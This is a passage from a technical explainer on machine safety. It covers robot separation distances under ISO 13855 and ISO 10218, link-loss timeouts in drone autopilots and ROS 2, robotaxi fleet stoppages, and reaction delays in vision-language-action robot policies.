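
The part of the stopping distance that grows in proportion to speed gives the reaction time, and the part that grows with the square of speed gives the deceleration. The robot reacted in 0.11 s and slowed at 5 m/s². It needed 0.22 m to stop from 1 m/s and 0.63 m from 2 m/s.

Szabo and colleagues then repeated the runs with the laser scanners that would detect people, which added 0.25 s of delay. For safety, they calculated upper limits on both delays at 99.9% confidence and used a total of 0.41 s. They had not tried to speed up the data links and considered the delays too long for a real factory.

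### What changed in 2024 and 2025

The new edition of ISO 13855 took effect in November 2024. Its basic formula for a fixed machine is

S = K × T + DDS + Z

K is the person's speed, and T is the time from detection to standstill. If engineers measure T, they must use the highest of ten measurements. DDS is how far a person can reach past the protective device, and Z is the sum of other additions, such as measurement error.

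DGUV's worked examples show how much these additions matter. In each, the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the machine stops within 0.3 s, so the person covers 0.48 m. If the sensor reliably detects objects 55 mm wide, the required distance is 0.97 m. If it detects only objects of 70 mm or more, the distance is 1.45 m, because the sensor may miss an outstretched arm and the engineer must add 0.85 m to allow for it. The 15 mm difference in detectable size therefore adds about 0.48 m, as far as the person walks before the machine stops. With the 70 mm sensor and DGUV's allowance of 50 mm for measurement error, the robot in the first example would need 2.07 m instead of 1.4 m.

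For hazards that move, the new edition adds a term for the change in the hazard's position:

SM = v × T − ½d × tm² + ½a × tr²

Here *v* is the machine's speed, *d* its deceleration, *a* any acceleration before it brakes, tm the time it spends braking and tr the control system's response time. For the example robot, which does not accelerate, this gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 m, the same as the two robot terms of ISO/TS 15066.

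A new edition of ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, also appeared in February 2025. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who build complete workplaces. The 2011 edition listed speed and separation monitoring among four ways for people and robots to work together, but gave few details. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Part 2 now contains most of ISO/TS 15066, which was previously only a supplement to the standard. It also drops the term "collaborative robot", because the same arm can be safe with a soft gripper and dangerous with a knife.

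Part 1 adds safety functions that keep the robot's stopping time or stopping distance within a set limit, for example by slowing the arm when it carries a heavy load. Robots with these functions do not need the table of stopping data. Integrators can then calculate with one fixed number, although the robot may work more slowly than it could.

The new edition also sets two levels of reliability for safety functions. Robots with a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 N and a speed of up to 250 mm/s need only performance level b, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. All others need level d, which allows fewer than one per million hours. These rates cover only failures of the safety system, so they exclude cases where a person moves faster than the system was designed for.

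### NIST's trials with a mannequin

Szabo and colleagues tested an early version of the separation formula in August and September 2011, while the committee was still writing ISO/TS 15066. A seven-axis robot hung from an overhead rail and moved back and forth over about 2 m. Two laser scanners, 0.4 m above the floor on opposite sides of the workspace, tracked anything that moved. The researchers pushed a mannequin on a rolling platform toward the robot, while six infrared cameras independently measured the positions of both to within 5.3 cm. The robot passed if it stopped before the distance between them fell to 1.15 m, the allowance for the size of the person and the robot and for measurement errors.

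In one trial, the software assumed that a person always approaches at 2 m/s. The robot moved at 0.5 m/s and stopped in time in all four approaches. In the other trials, the software used the mannequin's measured speed. The robot stopped in time at 0.5 and 1 m/s, but at 2 m/s it was still moving when the distance reached 1.15 m. Szabo and colleagues suggest that errors in the mannequin's measured position caused the late stop.

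Another possible cause is an error in their published calculation, which sets the stopping threshold for the first trial at 2.15 m instead of 2.4 m because it includes only 0.9 m of the 1.15 m allowance. If the software used the lower figure, a mannequin approaching at 2 m/s would have crossed the 1.15 m line just before the robot began to brake, so the researchers presumably pushed it more slowly. They also used their best estimate of the robot's deceleration, 5 m/s², rather than their cautious lower limit of 4.55 m/s². At 2 m/s, the lower value adds 4 cm to the braking distance.

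The trials therefore support the method at low speed better than they support the exact distances. There were also few of them, and they used a rolling mannequin, which does not swing its arms or change course unexpectedly as a person might. A US technical report on test methods for such systems is meant to give engineers a common way to validate separation distances. StandICT.eu's *RIA TR R15.1006-202X* lists it as under development.

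### People who run, fall, reach or crawl

The example robot needs half a second to stop. In that time, a person running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m instead of the expected 0.8 m. If the robot begins to react when the runner is 1.4 m away, the two meet after 0.37 s. By then the robot has slowed from 1 m/s to about 0.3 m/s, so most of the impact force comes from the runner. The 0.3 m of allowances would cover speeds of up to 2.2 m/s, but only if the sensors made no errors and nobody stretched out an arm.

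A falling person can also move faster than either constant in ISO 13855. If a person 1.7 m tall topples forward like a stiff pole, their head reaches a horizontal speed of about 2.7 m/s. A person who trips at the edge of the monitored area can therefore cover the distance faster than the formula allows for, even if they were standing still a moment earlier.

Sensors near the floor, like NIST's scanners, detect a person's legs, but a leaning person's head and hands can be far ahead of their feet. ISO 13855 requires an allowance of 1.2 m for someone who bends over a horizontal monitored area with an arm outstretched. Three-dimensional sensors can detect the upper body directly, but they must also monitor the space between themselves and the robot, because a large object there could hide a person below it.

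People can also crawl under the monitored area, which the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 allowed to begin up to 300 mm above the floor. DGUV asked 43 schoolchildren aged at least 14, the youngest age the standard covers, to crawl under an invisible monitored area. At a height of 300 mm, 41 succeeded, and at 250 mm, 30 of 41 did. Only one succeeded at 200 mm, which is now the normal limit for sensors that detect only whole-body access. The children crawled at up to about 0.4 m/s, so the danger was that the sensor would never detect them, not that they would arrive too quickly.

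### Worn brakes, hidden people and moving bases

A separation distance that was correct at installation can later become too short. If the brakes in the example lose a fifth of their force, the robot takes 0.5 s to stop and needs 1.61 m. The 0.21 m shortfall uses up most of the allowances but causes no visible problem, because the robot still stops before it touches anyone walking normally. The new ISO 13855 includes a supplement for weakening brakes on moving machinery, and repeating the stopping test periodically would reveal gradual wear.

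The formula also assumes that the measured distance is correct. NIST's software learned the positions of fixed objects such as conveyor legs and then ignored those spots. If someone moved an object without updating the software, a person could enter through its old spot undetected. One person could also hide another from the scanners. Szabo and colleagues wrote software that identified the hidden areas, but had not yet connected it to the part that stopped the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) notes that a camera's view can also be blocked, and the software may then misjudge the position of a hidden body part.

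Mounting the arm on a mobile base changes almost every term. If the base drives at 1 m/s while the arm extends at 1 m/s in the same direction, the gripper approaches at 2 m/s. With the example's deceleration, the separation distance rises from 1.4 to 2.74 m. A hard stop may also tip the base over. The sensors move with the robot, so the software can no longer compare their readings with a fixed background.

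Hartmann and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 defines mobile platforms but excludes integrating robots into them. Engineers still want robots on mobile platforms. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* discusses three ways to protect people from a robot that fastens parts to an aircraft fuselage: a fence, sensors at fixed positions, and an autonomous robot with a safety space that changes as the robot moves.

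### What the distance costs in production

Szabo and colleagues call a robot standing still "very safe yet very unproductive". If an arm can reach 1 m in every direction, a separation distance of 1.4 m makes it react to people within an area of 18 m². At 2.07 m, the distance with the 70 mm sensor, the area is almost 30 m², and anyone who takes a shortcut through it interrupts the work.

According to *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, most safety improvements have reduced efficiency, which makes people less willing to accept robots working beside them. Large monitored areas can also undermine safety. DGUV warns that an area that gets in the way gives workers a reason to bypass the system. In its studies, some people kept well away from the monitored area, while others were willing to enter it if doing so hardly slowed their work. A warning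 zone around the area reduced intrusions.

Many installations are simpler than the formula permits. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual three-zone arrangement, in which the robot runs at full speed, runs at reduced speed or stops. The system does not measure the person's speed. *Safe physical HRI* instead compares individual points on the body with points on the robot. In its demonstration, the robot slowed down at 1.58 m and stopped when the person's head came within 0.85 m. This restricts the robot less than a zone around its base, because the arm may be pointing away from the person.

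*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes another common practice, in which the robot's speed is always set for the most dangerous collision possible at that workplace. It proposes using neural networks to locate people and letting the robot speed up when they are far enough away. However, if a network fails to detect someone, the speed limit is wrong because it doesn't account for that person.

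A system can go further and adjust the robot's speed continuously. Solving the separation formula for the robot's speed gives

highest robot speed = √(u² + (aT)² + 2a(S − A)) − aT − u

where *u* is the person's speed, *a* the robot's deceleration, *T* the reaction time, *S* the present distance and *A* the sum of the allowances. The table uses the example's values of 2.5 m/s², 0.1 s and 0.3 m:

| Distance | Robot speed if the person may walk at 1.6 m/s | Robot speed if the person stands still |
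|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 0.18 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.62 m/s | 1.64 m/s |
| 1.4 m | 1.00 m/s | 2.11 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.49 m/s | 2.68 m/s |

### Predicting where the person will go

The last column shows why researchers want to predict human movement. A worker tightening a screw 0.6 m away will probably stay there for the next half second, and a robot that relies on this can move more than five times as fast.

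If the robot does so and the worker suddenly steps toward it at 1.6 m/s, they collide after 0.24 s, while the robot is still moving at about 0.65 m/s. If the system makes 500 such predictions a day and 99.9% of them are right, it will be wrong about once every two days. Only some of these errors would lead to a collision, and the integrator would have to show how many.

With a fixed speed of 1.6 m/s, the guarantee covers every path a person can take at or below that speed, whatever the person intends. A prediction covers only likely movements and is least reliable for rare ones, such as a stumble or a grab for a falling tool, because the training data contain few examples of them. Evidence that the prediction is reliable may also no longer apply when the factory changes the task or hires new workers.

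Using a person's measured speed already involves a simple prediction. NIST's tracking software assumed that people keep moving at a constant speed, so it detected a sudden start only after a delay.

Designers can keep the fixed limit and use predictions only for planning. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) turns the separation rule into a speed cap and plans the robot's movements around it, based on an uncertain estimate of the person's position and motion. If the planner predicts that someone will walk past on the left, the robot can work on the right first. As long as the cap still assumes a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a wrong prediction only makes the robot slow down or wait. But under that assumption the robot can still move at only 0.18 m/s beside the worker with the screw.

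## Drones, mobile robots and robotaxis that lose their command link

Drones, delivery robots and driverless taxis often depend on a person or computer elsewhere, connected by a radio or mobile network that can fail. If no command or heartbeat arrives within a set time, called the link timeout, the machine acts on its own. A watchdog inside a throttle computer can often fix a fault with a reset, but a drone can't reset a transmitter several kilometres away. The designer therefore has to choose what the machine does after the timeout as well as how long it waits.

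### Default timeouts in two drone autopilots

PX4 and ArduPilot are open-source autopilots that run on board a drone and keep it level and on course. A drone that loses its link can therefore stay in the air, but it may be flying in the wrong direction. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* warns that the timeout for the pilot's stick commands must be short, because the drone follows the last known stick position until the timer runs out. With the default timeout of half a second, a drone moving at 12 m/s flies 6 m on an old command.

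PX4 then makes the drone hold its position for five seconds before it flies home. The pause gives the operator time to notice the problem and the radio time to reconnect. During the pause, the operator can take over by switching flight modes, but moving the sticks has no effect. PX4's *Parameter Reference* gives these defaults for version 1.16:

| What stops arriving | Timeout | Default response |
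|---|---|---|
| The pilot's stick commands | 0.5 s | Hold for 5 s, then return home |
| Commands from an external computer | 1 s | Switch to a mode in which the pilot flies |
| Contact with the ground station | 10 s | None |
| Contact over a high-latency link, such as a satellite | 120 s | None |

A drone on a programmed route doesn't need constant contact with its ground station, so the longer timeouts are reasonable. But it will return home when the ground station fails only if the operator has enabled that response.

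ArduPilot's multicopter software waits five seconds for a heartbeat from the ground station, according to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*. If none arrives, the copter does nothing, lands, returns home directly or tries to retrace its path, depending on the settings. If the link comes back, the copter stays in the new mode until the pilot changes it, so an intermittent connection does not make it switch modes repeatedly.

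The timer detects that messages have stopped, but not why. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* lists possible causes that include the pilot switching off the transmitter, the vehicle going out of range and a broken wire. Returning home can help if the drone is out of range, because it flies back toward the transmitter. If a wire is broken, returning home won't restore the link, but it may still bring the drone to a safe place to land.

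### Signs of life from the wrong program

An external computer can fly a PX4 drone by sending it target positions or speeds. PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* requires at least two messages per second to show that the computer is working. The messages must arrive at this rate for a second before the drone accepts outside control. If the rate later falls below that minimum, the drone leaves offboard mode after a timeout.

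With MAVLink, the message format that most such drones use, each command also shows that the sender is still active. With ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software, a separate message can serve this purpose. A programmer might have a simple timer send that message while a neural network calculates the speeds. If the network stops, the timer keeps sending the message and the drone keeps flying at the last speed it received. The Camry's throttle computer had a similar weakness, because an interrupt routine restarted the watchdog even if other tasks had stopped.

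MAVSDK, a library for programs that communicate with drones, has an option, described in *Heartbeat Watchdog*, to send heartbeats only while the application keeps confirming that it is healthy. The option is off by default, and its shortest timeout is two seconds. If the drone then waits another five seconds for a heartbeat, about seven seconds can pass between the application's last confirmation and the drone's response, during which a drone flying at 12 m/s travels about 84 m.

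Speed commands need an expiry time much more than position commands do. A drone sent to a position stops when it gets there, even if it receives no further commands, but a speed command alone doesn't tell it where to stop.

### Command timeouts in ROS 2

ROS 2 splits a robot's software into separate programs that exchange messages. Its standard controller for robots with two driven wheels ignores a speed command that is more than half a second old and sets the target speed to zero. If the designer has limited the robot's acceleration, the limit applies to this stop, so the robot slows gradually.

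The controller calculates a command's age from the time written in the message. If the link stores messages during an outage and then delivers them all at once, the robot ignores the old commands. But this works only if both computers' clocks agree. If the sender's clock is 0.3 s slow, a fresh command already looks 0.3 s old and has only 0.2 s left before the 0.5 s limit. If the sender's clock is 1 s fast, the robot keeps following a command for 1.5 s.

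A relay can also hide a failure. Nav2, the main navigation software for ROS 2, includes a program that smooths speed commands before they reach the wheels. If the planner stops sending commands, the smoother by default keeps using the last one for a second before it slows the robot. The wheel controller keeps receiving new messages during that time and as the robot slows, so its own half-second timeout never triggers.

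ROS 2 also has general settings for late messages. A deadline sets the longest acceptable time between two messages on a channel. Liveliness sets how long a sender may go without signaling that it is still running. Either the communication software sends this signal automatically or the application sends it itself. An automatic signal can continue after the application gets stuck, because the communication software is still running.

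Neither ROS 2 setting has a finite limit by default. Both only notify a program, so the programmer has to write any response, such as stopping the robot. They can also block messages when only one side uses them. If the receiver requires a message every 100 ms and the sender has no limit set, ROS 2 does not connect them.

### How far a robot travels after the link dies

The stopping-distance formula for robot arms also applies to a mobile robot that loses its command link, with the timeout replacing the reaction time. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s, with a timeout of 0.5 s and braking at 1 m/s², travels 0.75 m before it reacts and 1.125 m while it brakes, or about 1.9 m in total. With the one-second timeout of Nav2's smoother, the total rises to 2.6 m.

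The same calculation can give the longest timeout allowed for a required stopping distance. If the robot must stop within 1.5 m, the timeout can be at most 0.25 s. If it must stop within 1 m, no timeout is short enough, because braking alone takes more than 1 m. The robot then has to drive more slowly, and at 1 m/s it can keep its 0.5 s timeout.

A short timeout causes unnecessary stops because radio links lose messages even when they are working. Suppose the sender transmits 20 messages a second and each has a 5% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. If *p* is the chance of losing a message, the average number of messages until *k* in a row are missing is

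(1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p)pᵏ)

For two in a row, this gives 420 messages, or 21 s. The next table shows how the wait between false stops grows with the timeout:

| Timeout | Missing messages that trip it | Average time between false stops | Stopping distance from 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 s | 2 | 21 s | 1.3 m |
| 0.175 s | 3 | 7 minutes | 1.4 m |
| 0.225 s | 4 | 2.3 hours | 1.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 10 | 17,000 years | 1.9 m |

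Each extra missed message the robot tolerates makes false stops about 20 times rarer and adds only 7.5 cm to the stopping distance. On these figures, a half-second timeout looks far more cautious than necessary.

The 17,000-year figure is not realistic, though, because messages get lost in bursts when a robot drives behind a metal shelf or another device occupies the channel. Suppose the link drops out completely every 4 s on average, for 0.2 s on average, and loses nothing in between. The overall loss is still about 5%. If the lengths of the outages follow an exponential distribution, about 8% of them last longer than half a second, and the robot makes a false stop roughly every 50 s. To reduce that to one false stop every two hours, the robot would need a timeout of 1.5 s, and it would then take 3.4 m to stop.

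An average loss rate is therefore almost useless for choosing a timeout. An engineer needs to know how long outages last where the robot will work, and can find out by driving it there and recording the gaps between messages. The longest gaps matter most but are the rarest, so an hour of recording will probably miss an outage that happens once a week.

### False alarms from a working radio

ArduPilot's developers have argued since at least 2014 about when a copter should respond to losing its ground station. Mackay (2014), in *Copter GCS failsafe*, discussed a proposal to respond after five seconds without the station, even if the pilot had not been using it to steer. He worried that copters would land or fly home unexpectedly, for example after someone connected a ground station and later unplugged it. The current software still responds to an unplugged station if the operator has turned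 the failsafe on, but it ignores a station that never connected.

In *Failsafe Changes*, a discussion on ArduPilot's forum, a user reports constant alarms over a long-range radio link while the ground station's screen is still updating. The reply suggests that the timeout may be too short for that radio and that the user might turn the failsafe off for now. This is one user's report, and the thread does not confirm the cause. However, a pilot who turns off the failsafe to avoid unnecessary landings from false alarms also loses the response to a real failure.

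The heartbeat timeout in ArduPilot's software for underwater vehicles has doubled. *Safety Setup Page (Failsafes)*, an older guide, gives 2.5 s, while the underwater edition of ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* gives 5 s. A vehicle moving at 1 m/s travels another 2.5 m in the extra time, which matters little in open water but more beside a ship's hull.

A machine can avoid some of this trade-off by responding in steps, as a car does when it brakes gently before braking hard. According to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, a fixed-wing aircraft running ArduPilot circles by default after a short loss of the pilot's signal and takes further action only if the loss continues. Circling disrupts the flight little if the signal returns, so the timeout for circling can be shorter than one that triggers an immediate landing.

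### Why a drone can't just switch off

Cutting the power is the simplest response a timer can trigger, and it is often a good one for a machine on a factory floor. But a multicopter that loses power at a height of 50 m hits the ground about 3.2 s later at 31 m/s, ignoring air resistance. PX4 offers a switch that stops the motors, and they restart if the pilot reverses it within five seconds. A drone in free fall drops more than 120 m in that time, so at the heights where most small drones fly, it would hit the ground before the five seconds were over.

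PX4 ranks its possible responses by severity, from a warning to holding position, returning, landing and stopping the motors. The most severe, flight termination, can release a parachute. If two failsafes require different responses, PX4 carries out the more severe one.

Under this rule, a single radio failure that cuts both links can make a drone land partway home. Suppose an operator keeps the default return for lost stick commands but chooses landing for a lost ground station. The drone heads for home after 5.5 s. When the ground station's longer timeout runs out, landing takes priority, and the drone comes down wherever it is.

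The available responses also depend on what the drone knows about its position. To return home, it must know where it is and where it started. If the drone has lost its global position, PX4 can fall back to a landing that uses a local position estimate from other sensors. Without any estimate, the drone simply descends. Radio interference that blocks the command link may also block satellite navigation, so a drone that loses its link may be unable to return home.

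When ArduPilot's ground-station failsafe triggers, the software stops the motors at once if the copter has landed. In the Stabilize and aerobatic modes, it also stops them if the throttle is at its minimum, presumably because the copter is then probably on the ground. That assumption would be wrong if the pilot had briefly closed the throttle during an aerobatic dive.

A ground vehicle can stop when it loses its link, but stopping is not always the best choice. If a robot stops behind a steel shelf that blocks its signal, it stays where the signal is blocked. ArduPilot's *Failsafes* for ground rovers describes how operators can set a rover to hold its position, return home or retrace its path. Retracing takes the rover back to where the link last worked, but it moves without supervision, so it needs its own sensors to avoid anyone who has stepped into the path behind it.

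### Robots that fall when they stop

A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, but the usual rules for stopping machines assume that a machine stays stable without power. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on.

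A two-legged robot collapses after a category 0 stop. If a robot 1.7 m tall fell like a stiff pole from a lean of five degrees, it would hit the floor after about 1.2 s. A real robot's joints would buckle, which could make it fall faster and in a less predictable direction. It could hit anyone within 1.7 m. An emergency stop that protects people from a robot arm could therefore make a heavy humanoid fall on the person who pressed the button.

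Leaving the power on is not obviously safer, because a balancing robot has to keep moving to stay upright. If someone pushes it, it may have to take a step, perhaps toward another person. As a compromise, a category 1 stop lets the robot kneel or sit down before the power goes off. If that takes three seconds, the safety distance must cover three seconds of movement as well as a possible fall.

This compromise works fairly well for a lost link, because the balancing software runs on board and does not need the network. A failure of the balancing computer, a motor or the battery is harder to handle, because the robot then needs a controlled stop but can no longer perform one.

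ISO is working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, including machines on legs and machines that balance on wheels. ISO took up the project in 2025, and engineers from the robot makers Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics have taken part. The text was still a working draft that year, so the committee could change any requirement. ISO usually allows three years from the start of a project to publication, so the standard could take until 2028.

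No standard for robot balance is finished yet, so a manufacturer can't cite one to demonstrate safety. It can instead apply general machinery rules and do its own assessment of the risk of a fall, or it can keep people out of the robot's reach. Keeping people away makes it much easier to decide what the robot should do when it loses its link, because a robot that falls in an empty area damages only itself and whatever it is carrying. But it also defeats much of the purpose of building a robot that can work in spaces designed for people.

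### Robotaxis that lose contact together

A robotaxi's onboard software keeps driving the car if the link is lost. Remote staff typically respond to the software's requests for guidance, such as whether the car may pass a blocked lane, rather than steering it. If a request goes unanswered, the car may stop where it is. When a whole fleet relies on the same network, server or control room, one failure can leave stopped cars blocking several streets at once.

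In June 2022, more than a dozen cars belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped close together near Gough and Fulton streets in San Francisco and blocked traffic for hours. Cruise apologised but published little about the cause. Wired reported that over a 90-minute period, nearly 60 vehicles around the city had lost contact with a company server and stopped. Its report was based on leaked internal messages, not a published investigation.

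In August 2023, as many as ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district. Cruise said that visitors to a music festival several kilometres away had overloaded the mobile network. If this explanation is right, the cars stopped because of a shared network that Cruise did not control, and a second server would not have helped.

A shared timeout makes such events worse. Suppose 500 cars all stop where they are after 30 s without contact. A 45 s network outage then stops all 500, some of them in junctions or in front of fire stations. If the cars instead finish the current block and look for a place to park, most will reconnect before they cause an obstruction. This is possible only because the cars can still drive safely by themselves, which is also what makes the ten-second handover in automated lane keeping workable. A remotely driven vehicle can do this only if it carries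 software that can take over.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless cars stopped at a number of junctions, some with other Waymo cars behind them. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

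In a blog post three days later, Waymo wrote that some cars had waited too long for replies from remote staff. Its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send requests for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some early commentary had suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

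The fire and the power cut are well established. The backlog is Waymo's explanation, and the company is best placed to know but also has an interest in how the event looks. The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could handle dark lights in principle, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of crossings that ended in a long wait. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services in the state, said it was looking into the event.

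If Waymo's account is right, the problem was a shortage of people to answer the cars' requests for help. A heartbeat timer would not have detected it, because a connected car waiting in the queue still sends and receives messages on time.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a queue grows. A fleet of 500 cars has 20 remote staff who each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car drives for 50 minutes between requests, so the fleet sends about ten a minute and around five cars are waiting for an answer at any time.

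In a power cut, each car drives for only five minutes between requests. If no car had to wait, the fleet would send 100 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 40. The queue grows until 300 cars are stopped, waiting an average of 7.5 minutes each, and the 200 still driving send 40 requests a minute. A tenfold increase in how often each driving car needs help has increased the number of stopped cars 60-fold.

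The company would need around 50 staff instead of 20 to clear the requests with little delay, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It could also set a deadline for the reply. After 30 s without an answer, the car could pull over to keep the junction clear, but a car at the front of a queue may have no room to do so. The car could instead treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross without a reply. This would keep traffic moving but remove the human check in situations where the software had low confidence.

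Waymo chose to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It wrote that it had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that it was giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests in the next power cut. It will help less in an emergency that the cars have no information about, such as an earthquake that also damages roads and the mobile network, because many cars would again send requests about unusual situations at the same time.

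## Robots run by learned policies: timely, smooth and wrong

A drone can detect a lost radio link because messages stop arriving, but a robot arm run by a learned policy can hurt someone even when every message arrives on time and every movement is smooth. Many such arms now use vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

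### From camera image to motor command

*π0.7* (2026) describes a VLA from Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion parameters. Most of the network processes the instruction and up to four camera views. A smaller part, with 860 million parameters, produces a chunk, which is a sequence of 50 future actions. If the robot carries out 50 actions a second, a chunk covers one second. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 actions of each chunk before switching to a new one, so at that rate the model produces two or three chunks a second.

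A much faster controller turns these actions into motor commands. Humanoids need an extra layer to stay upright. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a company announcement, describes one system that reasons slowly about goals, another that sets joint targets 200 times per second, and a third that handles balance and contact 1,000 times per second.

The limits apply to the fast commands. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*, documentation for a research arm, sets limits on velocity, acceleration and jerk. Programs send the arm a command every millisecond. If two successive commands differ too much, the arm stops with an error, and Franka Robotics warns that lost network packets can also cause this stop. Programmers can turn on functions that adjust each command to fit the limits.

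The difference in speed between the two layers matters even for ordinary movements. If a policy moves a joint by 0.02 radians every 20 ms, the joint's average speed is a modest 1 radian per second. But if the software passed on each new target immediately, the joint would have to cover the 0.02 radians in one millisecond, at 20 radians per second, and the arm would stop. The software therefore has to spread each action over the full 20 ms.

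### Acting on an old image

A large model takes time to plan, and the world changes in the meantime. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measured this delay for π0.5, an older model from the same company. π0.5 took 109 ms to turn a camera image into a finished chunk of actions on a stationary robot, and 139 ms on a mobile one. It is still a common starting point for new robot policies, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026).

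At 50 actions a second, a 109 ms delay means that the first five actions of a new chunk are out of date when it arrives. The robot can stand still while the model plans, but then it cannot respond to anything during the pause. It can also keep executing the old chunk and switch to the new one as soon as it is ready, but this can cause a sudden change of direction if, for example, the old plan went over an obstacle and the new one goes under it. Averaging the two plans would send the arm into the obstacle.

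*World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) compared both approaches on a robot picking objects off a moving conveyor. Each approach scored only 20 for completion in five trials. The robot lost track of the object when it paused, and it moved too jerkily to pick the object up when it switched abruptly.

Planning time is only part of the reaction time. Suppose a mobile robot starts a new plan every 25 actions, and a person reaches into its path just after the camera takes the image for the current plan. The model receives its next image 0.5 s later and needs another 0.14 s to plan, so the robot does not respond for 0.64 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about a metre in that time. The industrial arm that NIST tested reacted to a stop signal in 0.11 s.

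Replanning more often lets the robot respond to new images sooner, but only if the model can produce plans fast enough. In a pick-and-place test described in *When to Switch* (2026), a robot that executed only five actions per chunk spent 2.1 s of a 12.6 s task without a new command. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) keeps the longer chunks and adds a small network that monitors the camera images during execution. If the images keep deviating from the network's predictions, the robot abandons the rest of the chunk and the model makes a new plan.

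### Real-time chunking and its successors

Real-time chunking, introduced by Black, Galliker and Levine, makes each new plan continue smoothly from the old one. Suppose the robot has executed 25 of a plan's 50 actions when the model starts computing the next plan, which takes six steps. The robot will carry out the next six actions of the old plan in that time, so the method fixes them as the start of the new one. It gives the following 19 old actions steadily less influence and leaves the last 25 actions of the new plan free. The model then fills in the rest, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture.

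Black and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with two-armed robots, including folding shirts, plugging in network cables and lighting a candle with a match, over 480 runs and 28 hours of robot time. Adding 100 or 200 ms of delay did not reduce how quickly robots with real-time chunking completed their work, but robots that paused to plan became steadily slower. The same delays made robots that averaged overlapping chunks oscillate so strongly that they triggered their protective stop.

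The method itself raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 ms. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, avoided this increase by simulating delays during training, so that the model learned to continue from actions it could no longer change. The total delay was 108 ms, compared with 135 ms for the original method, and robots built boxes and made espresso about as well and as fast with either method. π0.7 uses the training-time version and was trained to handle delays of up to 240 ms.

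Other successors deal with the old image more directly. *VLASH* (2025) estimates where the robot will be when the new actions begin. *Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network, A2C2, that corrects every action using the latest image.

Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared the methods on 40 simulated tasks with a smaller VLA. The approximate success rates were:

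| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to each new chunk at once | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time version | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH, trained for long delays | 57–61% | 55–56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

Twenty steps take 400 ms at 50 actions a second. That delay is long but realistic, since the model took about 405 ms per chunk on an older graphics card. The VLASH result is probably too optimistic, because the simulation supplied the robot's true future position, which a real robot would have to predict.

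Two differences may explain why real-time chunking did poorly in simulation when 200 ms of added delay did no harm in the tests on real robots. The simulated robot executed all 50 actions in a chunk before replacing it, while the real robots executed about half. Most objects in the real tasks also stayed still, so an image 0.3 s old was still nearly correct. An object on a conveyor moving at 0.2 m/s would have moved 6 cm in that time.

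In other simulations too, smooth execution did not fully make up for delay. In *SplineWAM* (2026), an ordinary chunking policy succeeded in 69.1% of runs when the robot waited for each plan and 65.1% with real-time chunking under delay. *ChunkTrust* (2026) reports that, with an added delay of 200 ms, real-time chunking eliminated about 95% of the waiting time but changed the success rate by only two or three percentage points. *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts the scene as well as the robot's position, and its success rate fell by only about 6% when the delay rose from 5 to 20 steps.

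*JEPA-Tuner* (2026) points out that a chunk of actions that continues smoothly from the last one is still based on an image taken before planning began. Smoothing can therefore make an outdated plan harder to catch. The robots that averaged their plans shook hard enough to exceed the limits and trigger a protective stop, but a smooth movement toward the wrong place stays within those limits.

### Two seconds to reach a hand

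Suppose a policy mistakes a hand for the object it should pick up. The hand rests on a table, 0.5 m from the gripper, and the arm is limited to 0.25 m/s. At that speed, the arm reaches the hand in two seconds. During that time the policy makes about four plans and the fast controller sends 2,000 commands, all on time and within the limits on speed, acceleration and jerk.

With a reaction time of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², the arm can stop in less than 4 cm. A stop signal at any point in the first 1.85 s would therefore prevent contact, but a limit that only checks the commands would not send one.

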